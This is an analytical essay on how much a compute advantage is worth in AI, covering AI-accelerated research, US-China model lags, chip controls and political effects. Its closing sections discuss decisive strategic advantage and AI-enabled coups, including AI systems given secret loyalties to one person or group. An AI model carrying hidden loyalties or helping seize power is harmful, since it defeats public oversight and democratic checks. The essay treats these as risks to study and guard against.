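AI systems that do research run on chips, which makes compute more important whichever side is right. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, which means it started at no more than 1%. As agents take over more of the work, a company that leads in compute also comes to lead in research labour, where a smaller rival could once keep up by hiring well.

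### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best outside evidence on whether AI already speeds up AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use.

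METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main measurement is AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

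METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If the rate of progress has doubled, it would be about 1.2 times the old rate without AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change, and that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

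The rate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports that METR considered two explanations. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, or Anthropic may tune its models less to benchmarks than other developers do. In Epoch AI's scores, Anthropic sped up from late 2025, but the best score across all companies kept rising at the same pace. Some of Anthropic's speed-up may have been catching up, which would not continue once it was in front.

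Readers also can't check the most important evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. That reason is believable, but it means the public case depends largely on one index. Mowshowitz points out that the released models alone could be explained by one sudden jump with no change in the general rate of progress, and that Anthropic's unreleased models make the acceleration clear.

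Anthropic's own productivity figures are larger. In the second quarter of 2026, each engineer contributed eight times as many lines of code a day as before, though Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. The company also asks each new model to make a piece of training code run faster. According to Tom's Hardware, the improved code ran at about 3 times the original speed in May 2025 and about 52 times in April 2026.

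Amdahl's law would predict progress only about twice as fast if code were 57% of the work, engineers wrote it eight times as fast and everything else took as long as before. Tasks like the speed test also have natural limits. Cunningham and colleagues note that if software already uses half of a chip's capacity, nobody can make it more than twice as efficient. They expect AI to cause "growth spurts" in the parts of research it helps with most, but they expect these spurts to fade when the other parts become the constraint.

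### Google DeepMind's different answer

A month before METR's assessment, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. Google DeepMind had automated some parts of the work, but people remained involved. Decrypt reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

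But DeepMind's new chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, credited recursive self-improvement (AI that helps to build better AI) for Gemini's recent success in an interview at the end of November, according to DeepTech深科技's *Gemini为什么突然又行了？* (2026). The two statements may be compatible, since AI can contribute a lot to progress without having sped it up yet. An interview remark is also weaker evidence than a formal assessment, even a company's assessment of itself.

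The results from Anthropic and DeepMind don't contradict each other either, since they concern different companies and Anthropic may use AI more heavily in its research. METR's August note *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) found no appreciable speed-up in the public record of improvements to algorithms. This puzzled METR, because in January a team had beaten the best known results on all five optimisation problems it tried, using a simple model and very little compute. Companies keep their best methods private, so the public record may leave out much of what has changed.

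### Davidson's three stages

In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, uses METR's results to ask whether AI research could keep accelerating with a fixed amount of compute. Davidson divides the feedback loop into three stages. A higher ECI score gives a developer more research labour. The extra labour increases total research effort by an amount that depends on how much compute limits experiments. More research effort then raises the ECI score again.

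Davidson finds the first stage much stronger than he had thought. Anthropic's models improved by about two years' worth of normal progress, and METR's report implies that this produced far more extra labour than he would have expected.

Davidson changed his mind only slightly on the second stage. Progress roughly doubled, apparently because of AI labour, while growth in training compute didn't speed up. This counts against the top row of the table above, in which extra labour is useless without extra compute. It is little evidence for or against the middle rows, which are closer to the view Davidson finds most plausible, that compute caps the speed-up at several times today's pace. In a version posted six days earlier, Davidson wrote that the result "rules out" the view in the top row. The later, softer wording is better because the result depends on METR's uncertain guess about AI's contribution.

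The third stage also looks a little stronger. METR thinks that factors other than AI contributed to the speed-up in late 2025, so progress may have become easier for a given amount of effort. Davidson argues that anyone who doubts that AI caused the acceleration should revise this stage upwards by more, because something must have caused it. The exception would be a surge in hiring or in compute for experiments, which matters because Anthropic's spending on compute has grown so fast. Davidson concludes that the evidence favours accelerating progress but isn't overwhelming.

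### Algorithms that work better at scale

Davidson's second stage depends partly on whether researchers can find better algorithms without ever-larger training runs. Some of the best algorithms, including the transformer, are scale-dependent, meaning that their advantage over older methods grows with compute. The usual measure of this advantage is the compute-equivalent gain, which is the compute the old method needs to reach a given performance divided by the compute the new one needs. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the transformer's gain over the LSTM as about 6 at 10^15 FLOP, 28 at 10^17 and, by extrapolation, 91 at the scale of the first transformers in 2017. Following the 2022 advice on model size and data instead of the 2020 advice makes no difference at 10^20 FLOP but reduces the compute needed by a factor of ten or more in the largest runs.

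These gains depend heavily on growth in compute. Between 2017 and 2025, algorithms became about 21,400 times as efficient when measured along the actual growth in training compute, doubling in efficiency about every 7 months. Had training compute stayed at 10^18 FLOP, they would have become only about 155 times as efficient, doubling about every 13 months. Most of that smaller gain comes from the transformer alone.

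This qualifies Ord's argument that better algorithms leave the scaling exponent unchanged. From 10^15 to 10^17 FLOP, the transformer's advantage grew roughly as the cube root of compute. If both sides adopted a new technique whose advantage grew at the same rate, α would rise from 0.155 to about 0.21. The leader in case C would then have 40% less reducible loss than its rivals, instead of 32% less. In case A the difference would grow only from 6% to 8%.

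A large developer is also likely to notice such a technique first, because it may look useless in a small experiment. Secrecy offers only limited protection, though. Forethought argues that even a badly built transformer would beat an LSTM so clearly at today's scale that any developer with enough compute would soon discover the architecture. Rivals in case A could rediscover the leader's methods quite easily, but those in case C might not have enough compute to see the benefit.

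Scale-dependence could make a feedback loop that runs on fixed compute either slower or faster. Past progress at fixed compute was slower than it looked, so future progress may be slower too. But today's much larger clusters may also have made techniques possible that nobody has explored yet. Forethought leaves the question open, and adds that nobody has measured scale-dependence cleanly for reinforcement learning.

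### When an edge compounds

Cunningham and colleagues work out the condition for AI progress to accelerate without any growth in staff or compute. They multiply three numbers:

- how many per cent algorithms improve for each 1% of extra research effort
- how many per cent research effort rises for each ECI point
- how many ECI points models gain for each 1% improvement in algorithms

If the product is above 1, each round of improvement causes a larger one. If it is below 1, each round is smaller than the last and the acceleration dies out.

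They estimate the first number at 1, because research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. The third is about 0.065, which corresponds to 4.5 ECI points per doubling. Progress therefore sustains its own acceleration only if each ECI point makes research about 15% more productive. They estimate from reported gains in engineers' productivity that the actual increase per point has been about 9% since coding agents arrived, which gives a product of about 0.6. They add that the figure has been rising.

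The conclusion is sensitive to the inputs. With 3 ECI points per doubling, the threshold rises to 23%. But if algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold, as one cited estimate suggests, the threshold at 4.5 points per doubling falls to 7% and the loop is already strong enough.

The same condition determines what happens to a head start, which shrinks if the combined strength of the feedback, E, is below 1 and grows if E is above 1. Suppose two developers have equal staff and compute and learn nothing from each other, but one starts with algorithms twice as efficient. The follower's efficiency is initially growing by 50% a year, and each developer's speed of improvement is proportional to A^E, where A is its current efficiency. After two years, the leader's algorithms are 1.6 times as efficient as the follower's if E is 0.5, still twice as efficient if E is 1, and 5.8 times as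 efficient if E is 1.5.

Unlike a head start, a lasting advantage in inputs is one the leader renews every year. Even with a product of 0.6, a permanent 1% increase in research effort eventually improves algorithms by about 2.4% instead of 1%, because each gain leads to further, smaller gains. If the leader in case A put in 1.5 times the research effort indefinitely and shared nothing, its algorithms would end up about 2.7 times as efficient as its rival's. Real leads should be smaller because methods spread to rivals.

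A capability lead can also bring in money to buy more compute. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, as demand for coding agents grew, and that Anthropic used its revenue and new funding to secure more chips. This loop between better models and more compute can compound even if the models don't speed up research, but only while customers and investors keep paying.

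### Equal shares, different leads

How a developer allocates its compute can matter as much as its share of the total. Google owns more AI compute than any other company, yet the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote in August 2026 that Google DeepMind was no longer a frontier laboratory, according to DeepTech深科技. Meta owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, more than OpenAI used, but Epoch AI cites outside estimates from mid-2025 that Meta used about half of its compute to choose posts and advertisements. When Meta prioritized frontier AI later that year, it could increase the compute behind its models without increasing its share of the world's chips.

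An invented example shows how far allocation can go. Two developers, X and Y, have 50 units of compute each.

| Use | Developer X | Developer Y |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 30 | 10 |
| Experiments | 15 | 25 |
| Final training run | 5 | 15 |

Y trains its model with three times as much compute as X, the same ratio as in case B, so it is about 4.8 ECI points ahead if their algorithms are equally good. Y also runs 1.7 times as many experiments, which may give it better algorithms later. X has three times as much compute as Y for serving customers. At the exchange rate given earlier, Y's better model is worth 2.0 to 4.2 times as much inference compute, so the two are roughly level on work that can be split among many copies, but Y is ahead on tasks that only the better model can do.

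X probably earns more and could use the money to grow faster. Suppose X quadruples its compute every year while Y triples its own, and neither changes how it divides its compute. X has more compute than Y from the start of the first year, but Y keeps the larger training run for almost four years. By the time X's training run is as large as Y's, X has 75% of their combined compute.

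## How many months a compute advantage has been worth

Besides points on an index, a lead can be measured by how long the follower needs to reach the leader's present level. If everyone's compute grows by a factor of g each year, the follower gets there after t years, where g^t = k. Solving for t and converting to months gives

lag in months = 12 × ln k / ln g

The result depends on what g includes. Training compute grows four- to fivefold a year, so g is about 4 if it counts only chips. The formula then gives the time until the follower's training runs are as large as the leader's are now. But the follower can match the leader's present model with smaller runs, because algorithms improve about threefold a year and most of the improvement reaches everyone. A year from now, the follower will need only about a third of the compute. If g counts shared algorithms as well as chips, it is about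 12.

| Case | Compute ratio (k) | Lag with g = 4 | Lag with g = 12 | ECI lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | 3.5 months | 2 months | 1.8 points |
| B | 3 | 9.5 months | 5 months | 4.8 points |
| C | 12 | 21.5 months | 12 months | 10.8 points |

Faster progress shortens the lag without reducing the lead in capability. In case B, assuming 3 ECI points per doubling, the leader is 4.8 points ahead whatever g is. If g is 4, the follower gains half a point a month and takes nine and a half months to cover that distance. If g is 12, it gains 0.9 points a month and takes just over five months. A rival that stays seven months behind while progress speeds up is therefore falling further behind in capability. The best ECI scores rose by 8.3 points a year before April 2024, so a seven-month lag equaled about 5 points. At 14 points a year, the same lag equals about 8.

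### The American and Chinese shares

The United States and China offer the best test of the formula, because researchers have estimated both their shares of compute and the lag between their models. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, collected data on about 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025. The United States had about 75% of the total performance and China had 15%. With this ratio of 5, the formula gives a lead of 14 months if g is 4 and 8 months if g is 12.

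Their dataset covers only 10% to 20% of the world's capacity, though they think the shares are broadly representative. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* has newer estimates, from October 2026, based on customs records. They put 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. With that ratio of about 7, the predicted lag is 17 or 9.5 months.

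Smuggling makes China's share hard to estimate. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median of 660,000 would be about a third of all the compute in the country, which implies a total of about 2 million. Across that range, the ratio of American to Chinese compute runs from about 5 to 9. As Epoch AI points out, these figures cover only chips that physically entered China. Chinese companies also rent chips abroad through the cloud, so they can use more compute than is located in China.

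The formula also uses the compute ratio between two developers, and a national ratio is only a proxy for it. OpenAI alone used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, nearly as much compute as all of China had. If the largest Chinese developer had a quarter of China's compute, OpenAI had about 3.5 times as much as that developer; if it had a tenth, OpenAI had about 9 times as much. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Larger Chinese companies, such as Alibaba, also train models, so a ratio of ten may be too high for the developers with the most compute in each country.

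### How far behind the followers are

Every model at the frontier of the ECI since 2023 has come from the United States. Epoch AI has measured how far Chinese models trail this frontier, and has separately measured the lag of open-weight models, the best of which are mostly Chinese. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, and its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model from the company formerly called Zhipu AI. The Decoder reports an estimate by Britain's AI Security Institute.

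| Who measured | Follower | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese models | since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | open-weight models | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average, or 6 by a stricter rule |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | about 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, all subjects | June 2026 | about 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, cyber tasks | June 2026 | about 4 months |
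| AI Security Institute | open-weight models | most recent estimate | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 at the start of 2025 |

CAISI uses item response theory, as Epoch AI does, but applies it to individual questions and weights five subjects equally. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, each with a 95% interval of plus or minus 28. Every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so the 460-point gap multiplies them by about 14. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving, GPT-5.5 has a 93% chance. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro about as capable as GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

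On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, its model looked about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, and two of them use questions that aren't public. One of these two, PortBench, tests how well models rewrite programs in another language. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% on it, and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Both models scored 96% or more on three mathematics benchmarks, so the lag had almost disappeared there.

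Epoch AI's figure of four months comes from a more generous definition. For each day, Epoch finds the latest date on which the frontier model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. It resamples the benchmark scores many times, refits the index to each sample, and counts the open model as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. Noisier scores make this easier, which shortens the measured lag. If the open model has to have the higher score outright, the lag is six months. The average gap was 8 ECI points (90% interval: 7 to 11), or about seven months at 14 points a year.

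The measured lag also depends on the date it is counted from. Suppose the leader releases a better model every four months, and the follower has just matched the one from eight months ago. CAISI compared DeepSeek's model with GPT-5 and counted from GPT-5's release date, which would give a lag of eight months here. Epoch AI counts from the last day before a better model came out, which would give four. Part of the difference between the two organisations' headline estimates therefore comes from how they count.

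The biggest dispute is over Kimi K3, which the Beijing developer Moonshot released in July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding. On the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12 (scaling01, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, 2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, concluded that China had caught up. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* puts the remaining gap at a couple of weeks.

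In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi estimates that the model is at least four months behind the frontier and probably six, with its pretraining further behind than its later training. thezvi considers this gap shorter than before, "but the months are denser now". UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the model significantly below the newest frontier models on cyber tasks. A lag of about six months seems much more likely than one of two weeks. DeepSeek's model looked two months behind on DeepSeek's own benchmarks but eight months behind on CAISI's. Z.ai also placed GLM-5.2 much closer to the frontier than CAISI did.

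Gaps in percent are even easier to misread, because a small one can represent months of progress. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index put the best American and Chinese models 2.7% apart, close to parity. But GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, released more than eight months apart, differ by only about 5% on the ECI.

### How well the formula predicts the lag

The table sets out the predictions for three compute ratios. Its last column uses a faster rate of progress, which the text below explains.

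| Comparison | k | g = 4 | g = 12 | g = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States and China, supercomputer dataset | 5 | 14 months | 8 months | 6 months |
| United States and China, customs data | 7 | 17 months | 9.5 months | 7 months |
| Anthropic and two Chinese developers, spending | over 10 | over 20 months | over 11 months | over 8.5 months |

The predictions based on chips alone are clearly wrong, since every one in that column is at least twice the average Chinese lag of seven months. By Epoch AI's estimates, DeepSeek V4 Pro took less than half the training compute of GPT-4, which came out three years earlier. If algorithms hadn't improved, it would be worse than GPT-4, but CAISI found it about as good as GPT-5.

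With shared algorithms included, the national ratios predict a lead of 8 to 9.5 months. That is close to CAISI's result for DeepSeek and somewhat longer than most of the other measurements, possibly because g has recently been higher than 12. At 3 ECI points per doubling, a rise of 14 points a year would take a 25-fold yearly increase in effective compute, a figure that includes the gains from reasoning models. A g of 25 lowers the predictions to 6 and 7 months, which fits the measurements very well. But this value comes from the same index as some of the measured lags, so the predictions are partly fitted to the measurements.

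Comparing ECI points directly avoids choosing g. At about 3 points per doubling of compute, an 8-point gap is 2.7 doublings, or a compute ratio of about 6. That ratio is between cases B and C and close to both national ratios. Epoch AI's interval of 7 to 11 points corresponds to ratios from 5 to 13. The conversion is rough, though. The ratio for an 8-point gap would be 4 if a doubling were worth 4 points, and 16 if it were worth 2.

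The formula gets the size of the lag about right, and it explains why a five- or sevenfold advantage in compute has been worth months rather than years. It isn't precise enough to predict whether a particular lag will be five months or ten. The measurements also disagree about whether the lag is shrinking. The AI Security Institute found that the open-weight lag has shortened since early 2025, while Epoch AI's average rose slightly, from three months (2023 to October 2025) to four months (early 2026).

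Slower growth in compute would change the results only a little. Stanford HAI (2026) finds that the world's AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If the largest training runs slowed to that pace and algorithms still improved threefold a year, a compute ratio of 5 would be worth 8.4 months instead of 7.8.

### Catching up without more chips

A follower can also close part of the gap by using its compute more efficiently. If g is 12, tripling its efficiency relative to the leader's shortens the lag by 5.3 months, so a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would be about 6 months behind instead of 11.

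Copying is the easiest way to become more efficient. Researchers publish methods, talk to one another and change employers. Even without the details, knowing that something works lets a developer commit people and chips to it with much less risk. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several developers had their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI releasing o1. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took about a tenth of o1's training compute, though its figure for o1 is a guess.

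Epoch AI doubts that copying can offset a tenfold disadvantage in compute, mainly because the large American developers can copy as well. They read DeepSeek's papers and can hire its researchers. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living. MiniMax and Zhipu AI also spend far more on experiments than on final training runs, which they wouldn't need to do if they could simply copy what worked elsewhere.

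Distillation favours the follower more clearly. It means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, and a leader has no stronger model to learn from. It takes little data. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. Epoch AI finds weak, patchy evidence that distillation can make a developer several times as efficient across a broad range of tasks, but doubts that the gain reaches tenfold.

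The benefits of distillation depend on the task and on the size of the new model. R1 scores 97% on MATH, a mathematics benchmark, and 72% on GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science questions. A distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters scores 84% on MATH but only 34% on GPQA Diamond. Testing it only on mathematics would make it seem much closer to R1 than it is.

Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 nearly matched GPT-5 with what may have been about an eleventh of the training compute. Epoch AI estimates 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP for Kimi K2.5 and, more speculatively, 6.6 × 10^25 for GPT-5. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148 on the ECI, against GPT-5's 150. Shared progress in algorithms over that time would explain a factor of 1.7 of the compute gap, and the 2-point difference in score explains another factor of 1.5. The remaining factor of about 4.5 could come from distillation,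 better training methods, or tuning the model to public benchmarks. The error bars on the two scores also overlap, so this factor could be quite different.

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). He said Moonshot had a platform that kept switching its means of access to avoid detection. Moonshot did not respond to a request for comment. thezvi also thinks Kimi K3 is "somewhat distilled".

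A follower cannot pass the leader by copying or distillation, because both depend on work the leader has already finished. The follower then needs perhaps three months for its own training run, while the leader keeps improving. To overtake the leader, the follower would have to find better methods. Epoch AI thinks developers with more compute are, if anything, more likely to find them, because they can run more experiments.

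### Secrecy and chip controls

When g is 12, secrecy lengthens the lag by a little under half a month for every month that it keeps the leader's new algorithms from its rivals. A six-month delay, for example, leaves the rivals' algorithms 1.7 times less efficient than the leader's and adds 2.7 months to the lag. Secrecy about a method that helps much more than average, such as the one behind the first reasoning models, would add more.

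Chip controls raise k, the ratio of the leader's compute to the rival's. Halving a rival's compute adds a one-time 3.3 months to its lag. If China lost all its smuggled chips, about a third of its compute, k would rise by half and the lag would grow by two months. Controls have a larger effect if they slow the growth of a rival's compute. If the leader's compute quadruples every year while the rival's only doubles, k doubles and the lag grows by 3.3 months each year.

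A measured lag is the time since the leader was at the follower's present level, so it understates how long a slower-growing rival will take to reach the leader's present level. With a ratio of 5, the rival whose compute only doubles would be 7.8 months behind by CAISI's kind of measurement, but would need nearly 11 months to get to where the leader is now.

China's own chip production is unlikely to prevent this in the next few years. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% as much in 2028 without foreign memory. Huawei is mainly short of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor. By 2028, Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei and to get 9 times as much computing out of each gigabyte, which together give it about 100 times as much compute.

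The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, uses similar figures to argue against relaxing the controls. It calculates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give China more AI compute than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 does arithmetic as fast as an H100, so this would raise China's stock from about 2 million H100-equivalents to 5 million. By the formula, that would cut the lag by about four and a half months if nothing else changed.

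Moonshot shows how much Chinese developers depend on foreign chips. According to Kratsios, it acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300, which the United States bars from sale to Chinese firms, and used others in Thailand. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) describes a Bloomberg report that Moonshot signed a deal for 32 servers with the B300, another banned chip. Moonshot disputes the documents. *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* (Chen, 2026) says the company is also looking for more Blackwell chips to build Kimi K4, a much larger model than K3.

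Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, including data centres abroad. A developer that loses overseas chips may have to release new models less often, and its lag behind the frontier grows by a month for every month between releases. If Moonshot went from six months between major releases to twelve, its average lag would grow by three months and its lag just before a release by six, even if each new model came out as close to the frontier as before. The lag of the best Chinese model would grow by less, because other Chinese developers would release models in between.

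Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts the possible Chinese lag at up to nine months under both chip controls and a crackdown on distillation. An increase from six months to nine is about what the formula gives for halving China's compute. That loss is noticeable but far too small to put frontier AI permanently out of China's reach.

### Released models and internal ones

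All of the lags above compare models that outsiders can test. Epoch AI warns that leading closed developers don't always release their most capable models, so the true gap is probably larger. The lag between the best models each side has internally is

internal lag = released lag + leader's release delay − follower's release delay

Suppose a follower releases a comparable model six months after the leader. If the leader used its model internally for four months before release and the follower used its own for only one, the internal lag is nine months. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and released it in April 2025, so a follower's lag behind o3 is about four months shorter when counted from the release than from the announcement.

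A leader that keeps its best model to itself also stops rivals from distilling it, which could slow their progress. Without that effect, delaying a release only hides how far ahead the leader already is. Followers may hold models back too, and Epoch AI reports that Alibaba has been moving towards closed releases. Since neither side publishes its delays, outsiders can't calculate the lag between their internal models with any confidence. That lag matters little to customers, who can only use released models, but a developer that uses its models for its own research benefits from them months before anyone else can buy them.

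## When a lead matters politically

A five-month lead in AI could win a company most of its contracts and still leave a government unable to coerce a nuclear-armed neighbour. Whether a lead matters politically depends on four questions:

- Over whom does the leader have it: rival firms, rival states, or its own government and citizens?
- In which task is its AI better?
- How long will it last?
- Can the others respond in time?

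Answering the last two questions requires comparing times. Suppose the leader needs T months to turn a new ability into a result that others can't easily reverse. T has to be shorter than the lag, because once the lag has passed, rivals have the ability too. It also has to be shorter than the time others need to stop the leader by other means, such as a court order, an embargo, a strike or a military threat.

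The table applies this to case B, where the leader is about five months ahead of each rival. Only the target changes, and the times are rough guesses.

| Target | What the leader wants | Time it needs | How the target can respond | Is five months enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival firm | To win a contract awarded next month | 1 month | Cut its price | Usually |
| Hospital with old software | To break into its network | Hours | Repair the software, which takes months | Yes |
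| The leader's own regulator | To get a rule dropped | Several months | Hire experts or use a rival's AI | Perhaps |
| Nuclear-armed state | To make it give in | Years | Threaten retaliation at any time | No |

The compute ratio compares the leader with other AI developers. Unlike the other targets, regulators, parliaments and voters have hardly any compute of their own, so the leader's ratio against them is enormous in all three cases. The leader is held back by the law, the models these groups can rent from its competitors, and people's willingness to refuse.

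### Whether a modest lead can be decisive

People who think a modest lead can be enough often have in mind a "decisive strategic advantage", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for an advantage large enough to take over the world. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks a lead of only months could be decisive in a rapid intelligence explosion. Those months could separate roughly human-level AI from far more capable AI.

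Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that such an advantage doesn't require a sudden explosion in AI capability. Kokotajlo gives countries Elo ratings and guesses that the Germany of 1939 was 400 points stronger than the entire world of 1910, enough for about a 90% chance of winning a war between them. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860. If a 30-year lead was once enough to conquer the world, and AI changes the world as the Industrial Revolution did but 10 to 100 times faster, then a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough. Leads of that length are common in technology.

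The leader also wouldn't have to innovate faster than all its rivals combined. Suppose there are 100 public discoveries, the leader has 12 secret ones, and each of nine rivals has 10 secret ones of its own. The rivals have 90 secrets between them, but each can use only 110 discoveries, while the leader can use 112. Kokotajlo expected leaks and spying to speed up much less than research, and noted that the Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project but still built its first bomb four years after the United States did. Given the fast but gradual change described above, Kokotajlo put the chance that one project could gain a decisive advantage at 30% or more.

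The atomic bomb is also evidence against the argument. For those four years the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, but it didn't take over the world. It had few bombs at first and good reasons not to start another war. Kokotajlo does say that a project able to take over might choose not to, but a lead has less political effect than its size suggests if nobody is willing to use it.

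Kokotajlo found a more damaging objection a few months later. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* explains that in the original post he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. A lead in time shrinks automatically as everyone speeds up, unless the leader makes much of the progress itself and keeps it secret.

Kokotajlo thought a lead as short as 3.6 months might be decisive, but only if the world were changing 100 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution. At the current pace of AI progress, the lags in cases A, B and C are about 2, 5 and 12 months, so only B and C are longer than 3.6 months. If AI progress had to become ten times as fast as now for the world to change that quickly, and the compute ratios stayed the same, the lags would shrink to about 0.2, 0.5 and 1.2 months, and all three would be too short.

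Kokotajlo replies that progress may be very uneven, and that it would probably be enough for a single corporation to do 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. Kokotajlo imagines the corporation taking over the US government through lobbying and activism backed by better technology, rather than fighting it. Paul Christiano, whose picture of gradual change Kokotajlo had started from, agreed that a major country could pull far enough ahead to win a war, but doubted that a company could. They therefore disagree partly about whether a small organisation can capture a large one, which we can't determine from a compute ratio.

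Economic feedback could also make a lead last. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) simulated competition between a leader and a follower under a wide range of assumptions and found two typical outcomes. In one, the early lead erodes because technology spreads and investment is slow. In the other, feedback passes a critical threshold and even a modest lead grows into extreme dominance. This can happen without AI that improves itself, because a leader can learn from the data its customers generate or spend its profits on infrastructure that the follower can't afford.

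A newsletter post about the report, also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, warns that two countries' AI models can become equally capable while their economies move apart. RAND also found that the follower gains much more by acting while the gap is small. If an income gap starts at 2% and grows by half every year, it reaches about 10% after four years, leaving the follower with five times as much to make up. The simulations don't establish which outcome the real economy is heading for, since that depends on feedback that nobody has measured well.

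### Coups and control of AI at home

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar look at the domestic version of the problem in their 2025 report on AI-enabled coups. Seizing power has always required many people to cooperate. Soldiers have to follow orders and officials have to keep the state running, so they can stop a coup by refusing. AI systems that could do their work would weaken that check.

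Davidson and colleagues describe three ways a person or small group could use AI to seize power. A head of state could fill the army and civil service with AI systems that obey only that person. Someone could build secret loyalties into systems that others then deploy. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, persuasion, hacking or weapons design.

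Only exclusive access requires a technical lead, and that lead need not be over other developers. If two companies are level but each uses its newest model for four months before releasing it, a handful of executives at either company could be four months ahead of the courts, the army and the press in their own country. A loyal or secretly loyal system would be enough even if it were only the second-best model, provided the government had put it in charge of enough weapons or offices.

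The best objection is that a coup takes more than capable AI. People still control most weapons, the public has to accept the new rulers, and the defenders would have AI too. In case A, the defenders could rent a model only two months behind the leader's. They could also download an open-weight model, and no company could switch off their copy. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) puts the best open-weight models about four months behind the closed frontier.

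The reply is that defenders need a working system before the coup starts. A coup can be over in days, so a ministry that takes a year to buy software gets little help from a model only two months behind the leader's. The objection is strong while people staff the military and government, and it weakens as governments hand more of that work to AI. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend that developers give several independent bodies access to the most powerful abilities, check models for secret loyalties, and build models that refuse to help with coups. These measures would be useful whatever the developer's share of compute.

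### Dispersal and the governance window

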